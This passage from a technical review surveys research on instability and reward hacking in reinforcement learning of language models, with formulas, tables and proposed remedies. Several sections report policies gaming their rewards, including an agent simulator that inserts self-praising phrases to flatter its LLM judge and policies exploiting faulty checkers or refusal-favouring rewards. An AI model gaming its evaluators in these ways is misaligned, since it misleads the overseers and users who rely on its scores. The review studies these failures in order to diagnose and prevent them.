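Majority voting should lock in mistakes even on a single problem. Suppose 60% of the policy's answers are the same wrong number and the other 40% are correct. With 32 samples, the wrong number wins the vote about 84% of the time, so training usually makes it more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states a proposition that the probability of the initially most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not it is correct.

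This doesn't explain why a policy would give the same answer to unrelated problems, because it should settle on whichever answer it favoured early for each problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the wider collapse to coupling between problems. All problems share the model's weights, so an update that makes an answer more likely on one problem can also make it more likely on others. In the paper's experiments, removing the direction that the problems' updates had in common stopped collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back.

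They also found that collapse grew with the size of the training set. This fits He and colleagues' finding that training on small, narrow datasets avoided collapse, even when all the initial majority answers were wrong. A faulty reward alone was therefore not enough to cause collapse in those runs. On larger datasets, He and colleagues found that every self-generated reward they tried improved the model at first and later damaged it. The timing depended mainly on the model's prior rather than on engineering choices.

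### Leaky tests without a collapse

Ordinary programming tests also have loopholes, but one controlled experiment found that training on such tests caused no visible instability. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short programming tasks. In the leaky condition, a program earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the hardened condition, it had to pass about 105 different tests per task instead. Both conditions used the same tasks, five random seeds and other settings, and Zhang registered the main predictions before running the comparison.

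| Measure after 400 steps | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra training reward in the leaky condition | 8.37 points |
| Held-out advantage of the hardened condition | 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74) |
| Programs rewarded in the leaky condition that fail the hardened tests | 14.5% in the first quarter of training, 15.2% in the last |

Held-out accuracy rose in both conditions, even though the runs had no KL penalty or reference model to keep the policy close to its starting point. In two other model families, Zhang compared how much training had raised the probabilities of falsely accepted and correct programs. After matching for length, Zhang found no detectable difference, with a resolution of about 0.001 to 0.0024 nats per token.

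Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the hardened ones, and confirmed that 48% contained genuine errors, so the original tests did have a loophole. Most of the other failures involved problems with the hardened tests or with running them. Untrained models also produced most of the common wrong outputs, so training did not introduce them.

The best policy under a KL penalty would also keep this share flat, since it leaves equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. Zhang's runs had no KL penalty, so the share didn't have to stay exactly flat, but it nearly did.

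This is good evidence that an exploitable reward needn't destabilise training. It is weaker evidence about active exploitation, since the policy's use of the loophole never increased. It didn't increase in 800-step runs with the other two model families either, but all the models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

### When the same mistake is accepted everywhere

A loophole is more dangerous when it rewards the same wrong answer on many problems. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this with 64 multiplication problems and a transformer small enough for the researchers to calculate the probability of every possible answer. Their checker accepted the correct product and one chosen wrong answer per problem. They varied how many problems shared a wrong answer while keeping the number of accepted errors fixed.

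| Condition | Wrong share of accepted answers | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| A wrong answer accepted on only one problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| The same wrong answer accepted on all 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |

Sharing weights can explain the difference. Suppose a fraction $u$ of the problems accept the wrong answer and the policy passes a fraction $V$ of the time on every problem. Writing the wrong answer has an advantage of $1-V$ where the checker accepts it and $-V$ elsewhere. If every problem influences the shared weights equally, the average push on that answer is

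$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V.$$

A wrong answer gains probability while the share of problems on which it is accepted exceeds the policy's pass rate. One accepted on 60% of problems therefore gains probability when the pass rate is 50%, but loses it once the pass rate reaches 70%. One accepted on every problem keeps gaining until the policy passes every time. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems on which the wrong answer was accepted no longer made a difference.

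For the shared answer, the final wrong share varied widely around its average, from 2% to 56% across ten seeds. The median was 11%, slightly below where training began. With three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten seeds, by 60 points on average. Yet the checker's reward at the two learning rates differed by no more than about 0.001, so an engineer couldn't have told from the final reward which policies were mostly wrong.

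At a learning rate ten times higher than the original, accuracy fell to 27.5% even when only one problem accepted each wrong answer. More aggressive optimisation made the policy exploit the same loophole more. A high learning rate can make training unstable too, so this result also supports the idea that exploitation and instability share a cause.

### Steady reward and falling quality

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives an exact condition for quality to fall while the reward rises. Let $p$ be the chance that the checker accepts an answer and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that correctness is $p(1-q)$. With dots for rates of change, correctness falls when

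$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p.$$

Suppose $p$ rises from 80% to 90% while $q$ rises from 10% to 30%. The reward improves, but correctness drops from 72% to 63%. This can happen without a sudden change in $p$ or $q$. In the paper's simulations, with the same initial values of $p$ and $q$, changing only the features of the rejected answers was enough to change whether correctness fell.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, saw a similar divergence in models that take images as input. The models had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones, but one reward checked only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model judged the true quality of the responses. For the 2-billion-parameter policy, the reward kept rising while the judged quality steadily fell, ending 0.98 points below the starting model's score on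 a ten-point scale. The judge classified 42.6% of the policy's responses as reward hacking.

Changing the reward to check answers against a reference turned the loss into a gain of 0.21 points, so the flaw in the reward, not the optimiser alone, caused the decline. A larger model helped less. With the original reward, the 32-billion-parameter policy hacked in 18.3% of its answers, but the judge still rated 54.9% of its answers worse than the starting model's.

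Yao and colleagues also tried an extreme reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. Policies trained with RLOO exploited the reward in 67% to 68% of answers, compared with 48% to 53% for GRPO, and the RLOO reward also rose faster in the 2-billion-parameter runs. The researchers suggest that GRPO's normalisation dilutes extreme rewards, which is consistent with the advantages each method assigns. If one of eight answers contains the phrase, its advantage is 6 under RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other seven, but only 2.65 under GRPO. The optimiser can therefore change how quickly a policy exploits a flaw that is already in the reward.

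### Why an exploit can make the reward jump

A sudden rise doesn't require a sudden change in the training process. Consider a policy that uses an exploit with probability $p$ and otherwise answers normally, and let the exploit earn $\Delta$ more. If training follows the exact gradient on two logits,

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

One factor of $p$ reflects how rarely the policy samples the exploit, as in Sinha and colleagues' model. The other comes from the softmax, where a rare option's probability changes only slightly when its logit changes. The table breaks down the time $p$ takes to rise from 0.1% to 90%.

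| Rise in the exploit's probability | Share of the total time |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 88% |
| 1% to 10% | 9% |
| 10% to 90% | 3% |

The reward hardly moves for most of this period and then climbs steeply. In a real run, chance determines when the policy first samples the exploit.

Majority voting could make the jump sharper. An answer such as 0 gets no reward on a problem until it starts to win the vote. As it wins on more problems, its average reward increases, and the shared weights make it more likely on the remaining ones. Zhang's policies had no similar jump because they already produced the false positives at the start, and those programs got no more reward than correct ones.

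The same equation describes a rare correct method that suddenly takes over, so learning and hacking can produce the same reward curve. A measurement fault, such as a change in the program that extracts final answers, can produce a similar jump without any change in the policy. An engineer can tell these three causes apart by saving answers from before and after the jump and scoring them all again.

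| Cause of the jump | Current scorer on the earlier answers | Gold score across the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Same scores as before | Rises |
| Exploit | Same scores as before | Stays level or falls |
| Measurement fault | Different scores | Does not change |

For majority voting, the engineer has to rescore whole groups, because each answer's reward depends on the others. The gold score also has to come from a separate checker that doesn't share the fault.

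### Entropy and the search for exploits

A policy with more varied answers might find a rare exploit sooner. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* comes closest to testing this. It studied majority voting and found more collapse in base models with higher entropy. This fits the idea, but models with higher entropy may also be less accurate, which would make their majority votes less reliable.

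Adding entropy during training didn't stop the instability either. A bonus for varied answers across each batch reduced the drift towards one common answer, but the policy then became unstable along another direction shared by the problems and still lost accuracy.

Yao and colleagues repeat a suggestion from earlier work that exploration can help a policy find better hacks, but their comparison of algorithms doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. DAPO uses a looser upper clipping limit than GRPO, which should help preserve entropy. Under the extreme refusal reward, DAPO produced more hacking than GRPO at 2 billion parameters, but at 8 billion it had the lowest hacking rate of the three algorithms.

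None of these experiments tests whether low entropy makes an exploit harder to unlearn. Researchers could test this by letting policies learn the same exploit at different levels of entropy, repairing the reward, and measuring how quickly each policy recovers.

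## Reports from large and agentic training runs

The experiments with exploitable rewards mostly used small models and short tasks. Developers' reports of instability in larger models, and in agents that act over many turns, show which failures occur in realistic conditions. These reports are weaker evidence about causes, because a team that needs a working model often changes several things at once. NVIDIA's researchers, for example, reset the reference model and cleared the optimiser's averages together. Teams also seldom rerun a failure just to explain it, and they choose which failures to publish.

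### Entropy that exploded

*LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a model that handles text, images and audio as one stream of tokens. When the team used GRPO to train it on questions about images, entropy rose sharply instead of falling. The policy produced garbled text, gradients surged and the reward declined.

The team traced the problem to a few tokens to which the inference and training engines assigned very different probabilities, and it attributes the mismatch to hardware or numerical precision. The inference engine gave such a token a probability above 0.4, while the training engine gave it as little as 0.01. For the other tokens in the same answer, the average difference was around 0.001. The number of answers with at least one difference above 0.4 rose along with entropy and the gradient norm.

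Truncated importance sampling delayed the explosion by only a few steps. It gives such a token a weight of $0.01/0.4=0.025$, which nearly removes that token's update, but the later tokens in the answer still contribute. Both engines score those tokens given the same damaged text, so they may assign them similar probabilities, which would keep their weights near 1. Corrections that average over a whole answer can miss the problem. If the engines assign equal probabilities to the other 999 tokens of a 1,000-token answer, the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.996.

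The LongCat team describes a feedback loop in which unlikely tokens enter the training data and training makes them more likely, so they appear more often. This loop can't be the full explanation, because GRPO raises a token's probability only if its answer has a positive advantage, and garbled answers presumably tend to fail. But penalising failed answers can also raise entropy, as it did when Jin and colleagues left answers with positive advantages out of training.

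To fix this, the team used two filters to discard whole answers before the update. One removes any answer whose entropy is more than a set number of standard deviations above the batch average. The other removes any answer in which the engines' probabilities for even one token differ by more than a threshold. The team reports that this kept noisy answers out of training, which suggests that those answers helped cause the explosion. The training objective applies both filters together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

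This is also uncertain evidence about very large models. LongCat-Next itself is a mixture-of-experts model with 68.5 billion parameters, but the team's table of reinforcement learning results comes from a version built on Qwen-7B, and the team doesn't name the model in its analysis of the instability.

The team doesn't describe a check for reward hacking in the unstable runs. The falling reward makes an exploit unlikely, as it did in the VeXact comparison. For image generation, the team combined several reward models and claims this reduces reward hacking. Scores on GenEval, a test of generated images, rose from 83.9 to 87.3. But GenEval measures object counts, colours and positions, which one of the reward models also scored, so the gain is only partial evidence that the policy wasn't exploiting the reward models.

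### Two failures in one project

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen team, 2026) reports both instability and reward hacking during the training of a family of models that simulate an agent's surroundings. Given a history of actions and results, such as terminal commands and their output, the policy predicts what the computer will display next. The larger of the two models has 397 billion parameters.

A recorded session with 20 turns can supply 20 training examples, one for each result to be predicted. The examples for turns 19 and 20 share nearly all their text. When the team trained on sessions split this way, training collapsed quickly. Using only one turn from each session solved the problem.

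The team doesn't explain in detail why shared histories cause collapse. Examples with nearly the same text may push the shared weights in nearly the same direction, so a batch would contain much less independent evidence than its size suggests. The team's remedy changed how examples were selected but not the scoring method, which suggests that a loophole in the reward wasn't the cause, but the team gives no curves or numbers for this comparison.

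A language model judged each prediction on five qualities, including factuality and consistency. The policy learned to add text that raised its score without making the simulation more accurate. It inserted phrases praising its own output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

The team used three countermeasures. It told the judge to grade predictable content by exact match, so praise in that content earned no credit. It removed the policy's reasoning so that the judge received only the prediction. It also added programs that check some predictions and return right or wrong.

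The checking programs probably couldn't have stopped the flattery on their own, because the team weighted the judge's score and the program's score in a ratio of 9 to 1. The judge's score ranges from 5 to 25, and the program's is either 0 or 25. If that ratio applies to each prediction, a wrong answer that gets 24 from the judge through flattery receives $0.9\times24=21.6$, while a correct answer that the judge rates at 20 receives only $0.9\times20+0.1\times25=20.5$.

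The two failures needed different remedies. Removing shared histories makes the examples less alike and a stricter judge is harder to flatter, but neither change fixes the other problem. This is good practical evidence that instability and reward hacking can be separate faults in the same project, though it isn't a controlled test, because the team doesn't report whether fixing one problem changed how often the other occurred.

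The team found the hacking by noticing the phrases in the policy's predictions. The team's own benchmark is a weaker check because its judge scores the same five qualities as the reward. Better evidence that the simulations were useful is that agents trained in them improved on outside benchmarks.

A third problem was a reward that gave the policy very little to learn from. In one version, the judge had to decide whether a prediction could have come from a real computer. If the prediction exactly matched the true result, the judge could only guess, so perfect predictions often received no reward. Training barely converged, and this could look like a stalled optimiser on a reward curve.

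### The Echo Trap

The Qwen team compares the collapse it observed to the *Echo Trap*, a pattern that *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports in agents that act over several turns. The RAGEN team trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters on three small tasks and a 3-billion-parameter model on web shopping. The small tasks were Bandit, choosing between two options with uncertain payoffs; Sokoban, pushing boxes onto targets; and Frozen Lake, crossing a slippery grid without falling into a hole.

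Early in training on Bandit, the policy generated varied reasoning about what the options' names might imply, but later it repeated fixed phrases. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforced reasoning that had happened to earn a reward and suppressed the alternatives. With both PPO and GRPO, performance on Bandit and Sokoban improved at first and then collapsed.

RAGEN proposes the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt as an early warning of collapse. With PPO on Frozen Lake, this spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On Bandit, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, while the reward peaked at step 120. On Sokoban, both fell together near step 10, so the spread gave no warning. Once gradient spikes appeared, at step 90 on Frozen Lake, 170 on Bandit and 110 on Sokoban, recovery was unlikely.

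A smaller spread in rewards can also be a sign of success. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time and 0.22 when it succeeds 95% of the time. The policy on Frozen Lake was close to optimal when its spread fell, so stopping every run whose spread falls would also stop good runs.

Entropy was also an inconsistent signal. Wang and colleagues list a drop in entropy as a mark of the Echo Trap in their introduction, but in their results they link collapse to rapid rises or erratic changes in entropy. Entropy declined steadily in the run they single out as healthy, GRPO on Frozen Lake.

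One attempt to delay the collapse was to train only on the prompts with the widest spread of rewards. On Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the data extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and training with 50% didn't collapse. But filtering also reduces the number of updates. If collapse came after a fixed amount of training data, keeping 75% would delay it to about step 133, and keeping 50% would delay it to step 200. The runs lasted only 100 to 200 steps, so this result doesn't show that the choice of prompts mattered.

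Reward hacking is an unlikely cause of these collapses. The game itself determines whether the agent succeeded, and Wang and colleagues tracked success on 256 fixed test problems. They did find policies that earned high rewards even though their reasoning was incoherent or described a situation that didn't exist. Those policies still completed the task, so this counts as reward hacking only if the designer also wanted sound reasoning.

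The reward did little to encourage reasoning. Over 200 steps, the average length of the policy's reasoning fell from 307 tokens to 90 on Sokoban and from 66 to 18 on Bandit. A policy trained without a reasoning section did about as well on Sokoban, with a success rate of 20.7% compared with 21.5% for the policy trained with one.

### Varied reasoning that ignores the input

A policy's output can stay varied while depending less on the prompt. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this *template collapse* in *RAGEN-2*. Policy entropy can't detect this collapse because it measures how varied the answers to one prompt are, not whether they suit that prompt.

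They separate the two with a standard identity from information theory. Let $X$ be the input and $Z$ the reasoning that the policy writes. Then

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X).$$

The last term is how much the reasoning varies for a given input, which entropy plots approximate. The *mutual information* $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, and a policy picks its reasoning at random from four fixed texts.

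| Policy | Entropy for one prompt (nats) | Entropy over both prompts (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different four texts for each prompt | 1.39 | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| Same four texts for both prompts | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

An engineer who plots only the entropy for each prompt would see no difference between these policies.

Real reasoning has far too many possible forms for an exact calculation. Wang and colleagues therefore take $G$ pieces of reasoning for each of $P$ prompts and calculate how likely each piece would be under every prompt in the batch:

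$$\hat I=\frac1{PG}\sum_{i,k}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z_{i,k}\mid x_i)-\log\frac1P\sum_{j=1}^{P}\pi_\theta(z_{i,k}\mid x_j)\right].$$

The estimate is zero if the reasoning fits every prompt equally well, and it can't exceed $\ln P$ for $P$ prompts, which is 2.08 nats for eight. The main versions also divide by the length of the reasoning and rescale the result. A simpler version counts how often the true prompt makes the reasoning most likely, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance with eight prompts.

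Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, trained on Sokoban, Frozen Lake and two kinds of math problems. Across runs with different penalties, entropy bonuses and filters, the best version of the mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the success rate. For entropy, the correlations were between −0.11 and −0.14.

Mutual information was therefore the more useful measure, but its correlation of +0.39 is modest and was the highest among several variants. Some of the correlation may also come from the filter, which tended to raise both mutual information and success. In one of the paper's comparisons, though, training on only the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts at each Sokoban prompt raised success from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

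The claim that entropy stays stable is also too general. In the plotted run without filtering, entropy spiked as mutual information fell. An engineer monitoring only entropy would have seen that something was wrong but couldn't have told what it was.

### The signal-to-noise explanation

Wang and colleagues think template collapse happens when the reward supplies too little of each update. Without normalisation, the part of the gradient that comes from the reward for prompt $x$ satisfies

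$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\|\le C\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)},$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the log-probability gradients. If every attempt at a prompt earns the same reward, this part is zero. The KL penalty and entropy bonus still change the weights, and Wang and colleagues argue that these terms wash out differences between prompts.

Their measurements support the first half of this argument. When they sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the part of the gradient from the reward grew with the variance, while the part from the penalty and bonus stayed about the same.

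The second half is less certain, because the KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, whose reasoning does depend on the prompt. An appendix to the paper derives that a policy close to the base model in KL must have similar mutual information. An entropy bonus is a more likely cause, since it rewards randomness regardless of the prompt. GRPO also complicates the account, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small reward differences, including those that are just noise.

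To test the explanation, they trained four policies on Sokoban. They ranked the prompts in every batch by reward variance and trained each policy on a different quarter.

| Prompts used | Success rate | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

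This is a better test than the filtering in *RAGEN*, because every policy trained on the same share of the prompts. Mutual information fell steadily from the first row to the last, as the explanation predicts, while entropy showed no clear trend. The low success rates are less informative, since a policy can't learn much from prompts on which all its attempts score alike. The table gives one result per quarter, so it doesn't show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

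Wang and colleagues don't report checking separately for reward hacking. But success in these games is hard to fake, and in their runs success declined after mutual information did, which also counts against reward hacking.

Low mutual information can be a symptom of reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues' policy learned to give empty answers that revealed almost nothing about the questions but satisfied a faulty judge. A fall in mutual information therefore doesn't show whether the policy is exploiting its reward.

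### Instability after tool calls

Agents that use tools read text they didn't write, such as search results and error messages. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026), an engineering post by Aditya Challapally, describes long training runs in which instability built up in the tokens written after tool calls while loss, reward, entropy and average KL all looked stable.

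Challapally plotted the absolute log-ratio of the policy's probability to a reference probability, separately for tokens before and after tool calls. In a small reproduction with an open model, the 95th percentile of this value rose steadily after tool calls but stayed level or fell in text-only contexts. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the rise, which is fairly good evidence that tool outputs contributed to it.

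The proposed mechanism is that tool outputs lead the policy to produce text that has low probability under the reference model, which makes the variance of the updates grow with the average of $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2$. In ordinary PPO and GRPO, however, the importance ratio divides by the old policy's probability, not the reference model's, so the formula describes those algorithms only if "reference" means the policy that generated the data.

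A few extreme ratios can do harm while the averages look normal. Suppose 99 tokens have a ratio of 1 and one token has a ratio of 40. The average absolute log-ratio is only 0.037. The *effective sample size*, which measures how many equally weighted tokens would be as informative, is

$$\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{139^2}{99+40^2}\approx11.$$

Because of one token, the 100 tokens are only as useful as about 11. Clipping removes that token's update only if its advantage is positive. The 95th percentile would also miss the token, because it ignores the most extreme 5%. Counting the answers that contain any large gap is a better way to detect isolated tokens like those in LongCat-Next.

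Microsoft's post treats reward hacking as a separate failure, and as a more likely explanation when tool outputs are narrow and predictable. It doesn't report a gold score or a review of the agents' answers that would rule out hacking in the unstable runs. A stable reward wouldn't rule it out either, because the reward curve is also flat once a policy has settled on an exploit.

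## What the remedies reveal about the causes

When a remedy works, it gives evidence about what caused the failure. If instability and reward hacking were the same phenomenon, a remedy for one should usually fix the other.

This reasoning has limits, because one remedy can act on two separate causes. A lower learning rate prevented a numerical collapse in *Beyond Precision*, and the policies in *Wrong the Same Way* exploited a faulty checker less at lower learning rates. The two problems could share a cause, or smaller updates may help with both for unrelated reasons. A remedy can also fail because of its settings. Truncated importance sampling prevented collapse in some setups and only delayed it in others, so one failure would not rule out numerical mismatch as the cause.

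### Keeping entropy up

*Clip-Higher*, introduced in *DAPO* (2025), raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 without changing the reward. A token with a probability of 1% can then rise to 1.28% in one round before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, compared with 1.2% under the old limit. If the token rose by the full amount every round, it would reach 50% in 16 rounds instead of 22. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit at 0.2 because widening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

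Entropy stayed higher with Clip-Higher, and Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 36% to 38%. The developers added their techniques one after another, so the size of this gain may depend on the order.

Cui and colleagues' remedies target the few tokens that should lower entropy most, those with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage. *Clip-Cov* drops some of these tokens from the update, and *KL-Cov* penalises the policy for changing their probabilities. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for Cui and colleagues' code in the verl training library, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high as under GRPO once GRPO's entropy had levelled off.

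The table compares average accuracy on mathematics tests. The first two columns come from verl and the last two from Hao and colleagues, who used a different set of tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8% | 47.2% | 44.7% | – |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% | 45.7% | 41.2% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% | 44.4% | – |
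| Entropy bonus | – | – | 44.5% | – |
| Larger advantages for uncertain tokens | – | – | 45.1% | 41.0% |
| STEER | – | – | 48.6% | 45.2% |

STEER, Hao and colleagues' own method, multiplies each token's update by a weight between 0.7 and 1, with the smallest weights for the updates expected to change entropy most in either direction. Each team's method came first in that team's comparison, possibly because the rival methods had less tuning. The averages in the first two columns differ from plain means of the listed test scores by up to 1.3 points. Plain means would put Clip-Cov ahead of KL-Cov on the 7-billion-parameter model, though both would still beat GRPO.

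The gains from entropy control are uneven. KL-Cov gained 6.4 points on the largest model but only 0.2 in Hao and colleagues' test, and Clip-Cov did worse than plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-14B.

Some methods meant to encourage exploration make entropy fall faster. One gives larger advantages to tokens at uncertain positions. Hao and colleagues show that updates at these positions change entropy most, so enlarging them speeds up any rise or fall in entropy already under way. Once entropy began to fall, it fell faster with this method than with GRPO. Yet the method's average accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 0.9 points higher than GRPO's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lost entropy is what limits accuracy.

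An entropy bonus can also raise entropy too far. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* that adding one to GRPO made entropy explode and the policy unstable. Rapidly rising entropy doesn't always lower accuracy, though. Hao and colleagues saw entropy climb rapidly with a bonus when they almost switched off clipping, but accuracy still ended at 46.0%, compared with 44.9% for GRPO under the same conditions.

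These experiments show that entropy collapse occurs, and can be reduced, even where there is little for the policy to exploit. They used mathematics and code tasks with checkable answers, and *DAPO* uses a rule-based reward specifically to avoid reward hacking. The experiments therefore can't show whether entropy control prevents reward hacking.

Two studies from the section on exploitable rewards come closer to testing whether higher entropy prevents exploitation. One uses a bonus for varied answers under majority voting, and the other uses DAPO under an extreme refusal reward. Neither suggests that higher entropy reliably prevents exploitation.

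### Repairing the reward

A faulty reward can destabilise training even if the policy doesn't exploit it. Early runs for *DAPO* penalised answers that hit the length limit, even when their reasoning was sound. Leaving these answers out of the update made training much steadier and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. The penalty seems to have acted as noise, since the policy gained nothing from it. So a reward change that stops instability doesn't by itself show that the policy was hacking the reward.

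A better test is to repair a reward that the policy does exploit. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this by training the reward model to give low scores wherever the human comparisons don't support high ones. Their method, called PET, solves

$$\min_r\ \max_\pi\ \big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\lambda L(r),$$

where $V_r(\pi)$ is the average score that reward model $r$ gives to policy $\pi$, $L(r)$ is the model's error in predicting the human comparisons, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that error. The policy looks for answers that the reward model overrates, and the reward model lowers their scores as far as the comparisons allow.

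Suppose the reward model gives a high score to garbled text that resembles nothing in the comparisons. Lowering that score hardly affects $L$, so PET lowers it. But if people preferred one kind of summary to another 90% of the time, removing the difference between their scores would raise the error from 0.33 to 0.69 per comparison, so PET is less likely to remove it.

Training two models against each other is often unstable, so Xu and colleagues use best-of-$n$ sampling at this stage instead of training the policy. In each round they draw 64 answers, pick the one with the highest score, and lower its score relative to an ordinary answer. They train a policy with PPO only after the reward model is finished.

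They tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter model. A larger language model compared the policy's summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty in PPO | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, changing only the reward model raised the win rate from 7.2% to 40.8%. KL fell by only about 40% and remained roughly ten times as high as in the penalised runs, but this drift did not bring the loss of quality seen under the ordinary reward model. Large drift can therefore occur without reward hacking, and the flaw in the reward explains most of the lost quality. The flaw may also explain some of the drift, since training pushed the policy less towards strange text once that text stopped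 earning high scores.

Xu and colleagues conclude that a pessimistic reward model makes KL regularisation unnecessary. Their results support this for one small model, but the advantage over ordinary PPO with a penalty was only 0.6 points. The result was clearer on film reviews, where PET without a penalty scored 98.3 and ordinary penalised PPO scored 91.8. The classifier that labelled the training data for that task also served as the true reward.

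The PET theorem doesn't explain why PPO succeeded. It compares PET with other best-of-$n$ policies, and choosing the best of 64 answers gives a KL of only about 3.2 nats from the policy that generated them. The PPO policy had a KL of 114, far outside the region where PET had searched for overrated answers. A longer run or a stronger model might still produce overrated answers. The comparison also omits policy entropy, so it can't show whether a better reward model preserves variety.

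### Penalties on drift

A KL penalty can reduce both drift and hacking, but that doesn't necessarily mean they share a cause. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, so it may reduce hacking only by halting the policy sooner.

A KL penalty also restrains several things at once. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates them for forward KL. Let $Z$ be the policy's probability of a correct answer, and let $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ be its distributions over correct and incorrect answers. Then

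$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(Z_{\text{ref}}\|Z)+Z_{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^+)+(1-Z_{\text{ref}})\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^-),$$

where the first term compares only the chances of being right or wrong. That term discourages the policy from becoming more accurate than the reference model, and the last one preserves the reference model's mix of mistakes. The paper's method, CoKL, keeps only the comparison between correct answers, so it protects their variety without holding down accuracy.

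The paper proves that an ordinary KL penalty always lowers the best policy's accuracy if the reference model is imperfect, even when the reward is correct, but the reduction can be tiny. With reverse KL and a reference model that is right 10% of the time, the best policy is right 45% of the time at $\beta=0.5$, 94% at 0.2 and 99.96% at 0.1. Many recipes use much smaller coefficients than these.

CoKL would treat a wrong answer as correct if the checker accepted it. At CoKL's optimum, such answers would make up the same share of accepted answers as they do in the reference model. This would keep an existing exploit from displacing correct answers but wouldn't remove it.

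Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{base}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}-1\right].$$

KL averages the logarithm of this ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so chi-squared penalises text that is rare under the base policy far more heavily. Suppose a policy gives 1% of its probability to a text whose probability under the base policy was one in a million. KL rises by about 0.08 nats, but chi-squared rises by about 100.

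Their theorem links this divergence to reward hacking. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the base policy's answers. If both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With $r=0.8$ and a chi-squared divergence of 100, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the proxy reward rose by more than six standard deviations. Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence would also close the loophole in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, raising the threshold from a thousand to a million reduced the KL divergence almost to zero, but the chi-squared divergence would rise from 100,000 to 100 million.

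In practice, the choice of divergence mattered much less than having a penalty at all. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models on a small reward model and scored them with a larger one. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each, a KL penalty raised the score to 16.81 and a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The standard deviation across five seeds was 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for chi-squared, so the difference between them could be chance, though chi-squared may give more consistent results. Xu and colleagues tested DPO with a chi-squared penalty, and it did slightly better than ordinary DPO on summaries (39.2% against 38.8%) and worse on film reviews.

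Under the theorem, the penalty strength should be proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that this keeps the policy closer to the reference when the proxy is less reliable. Setting the penalty this way requires an estimate of $r$, which developers can't calculate without some measure of the true reward.

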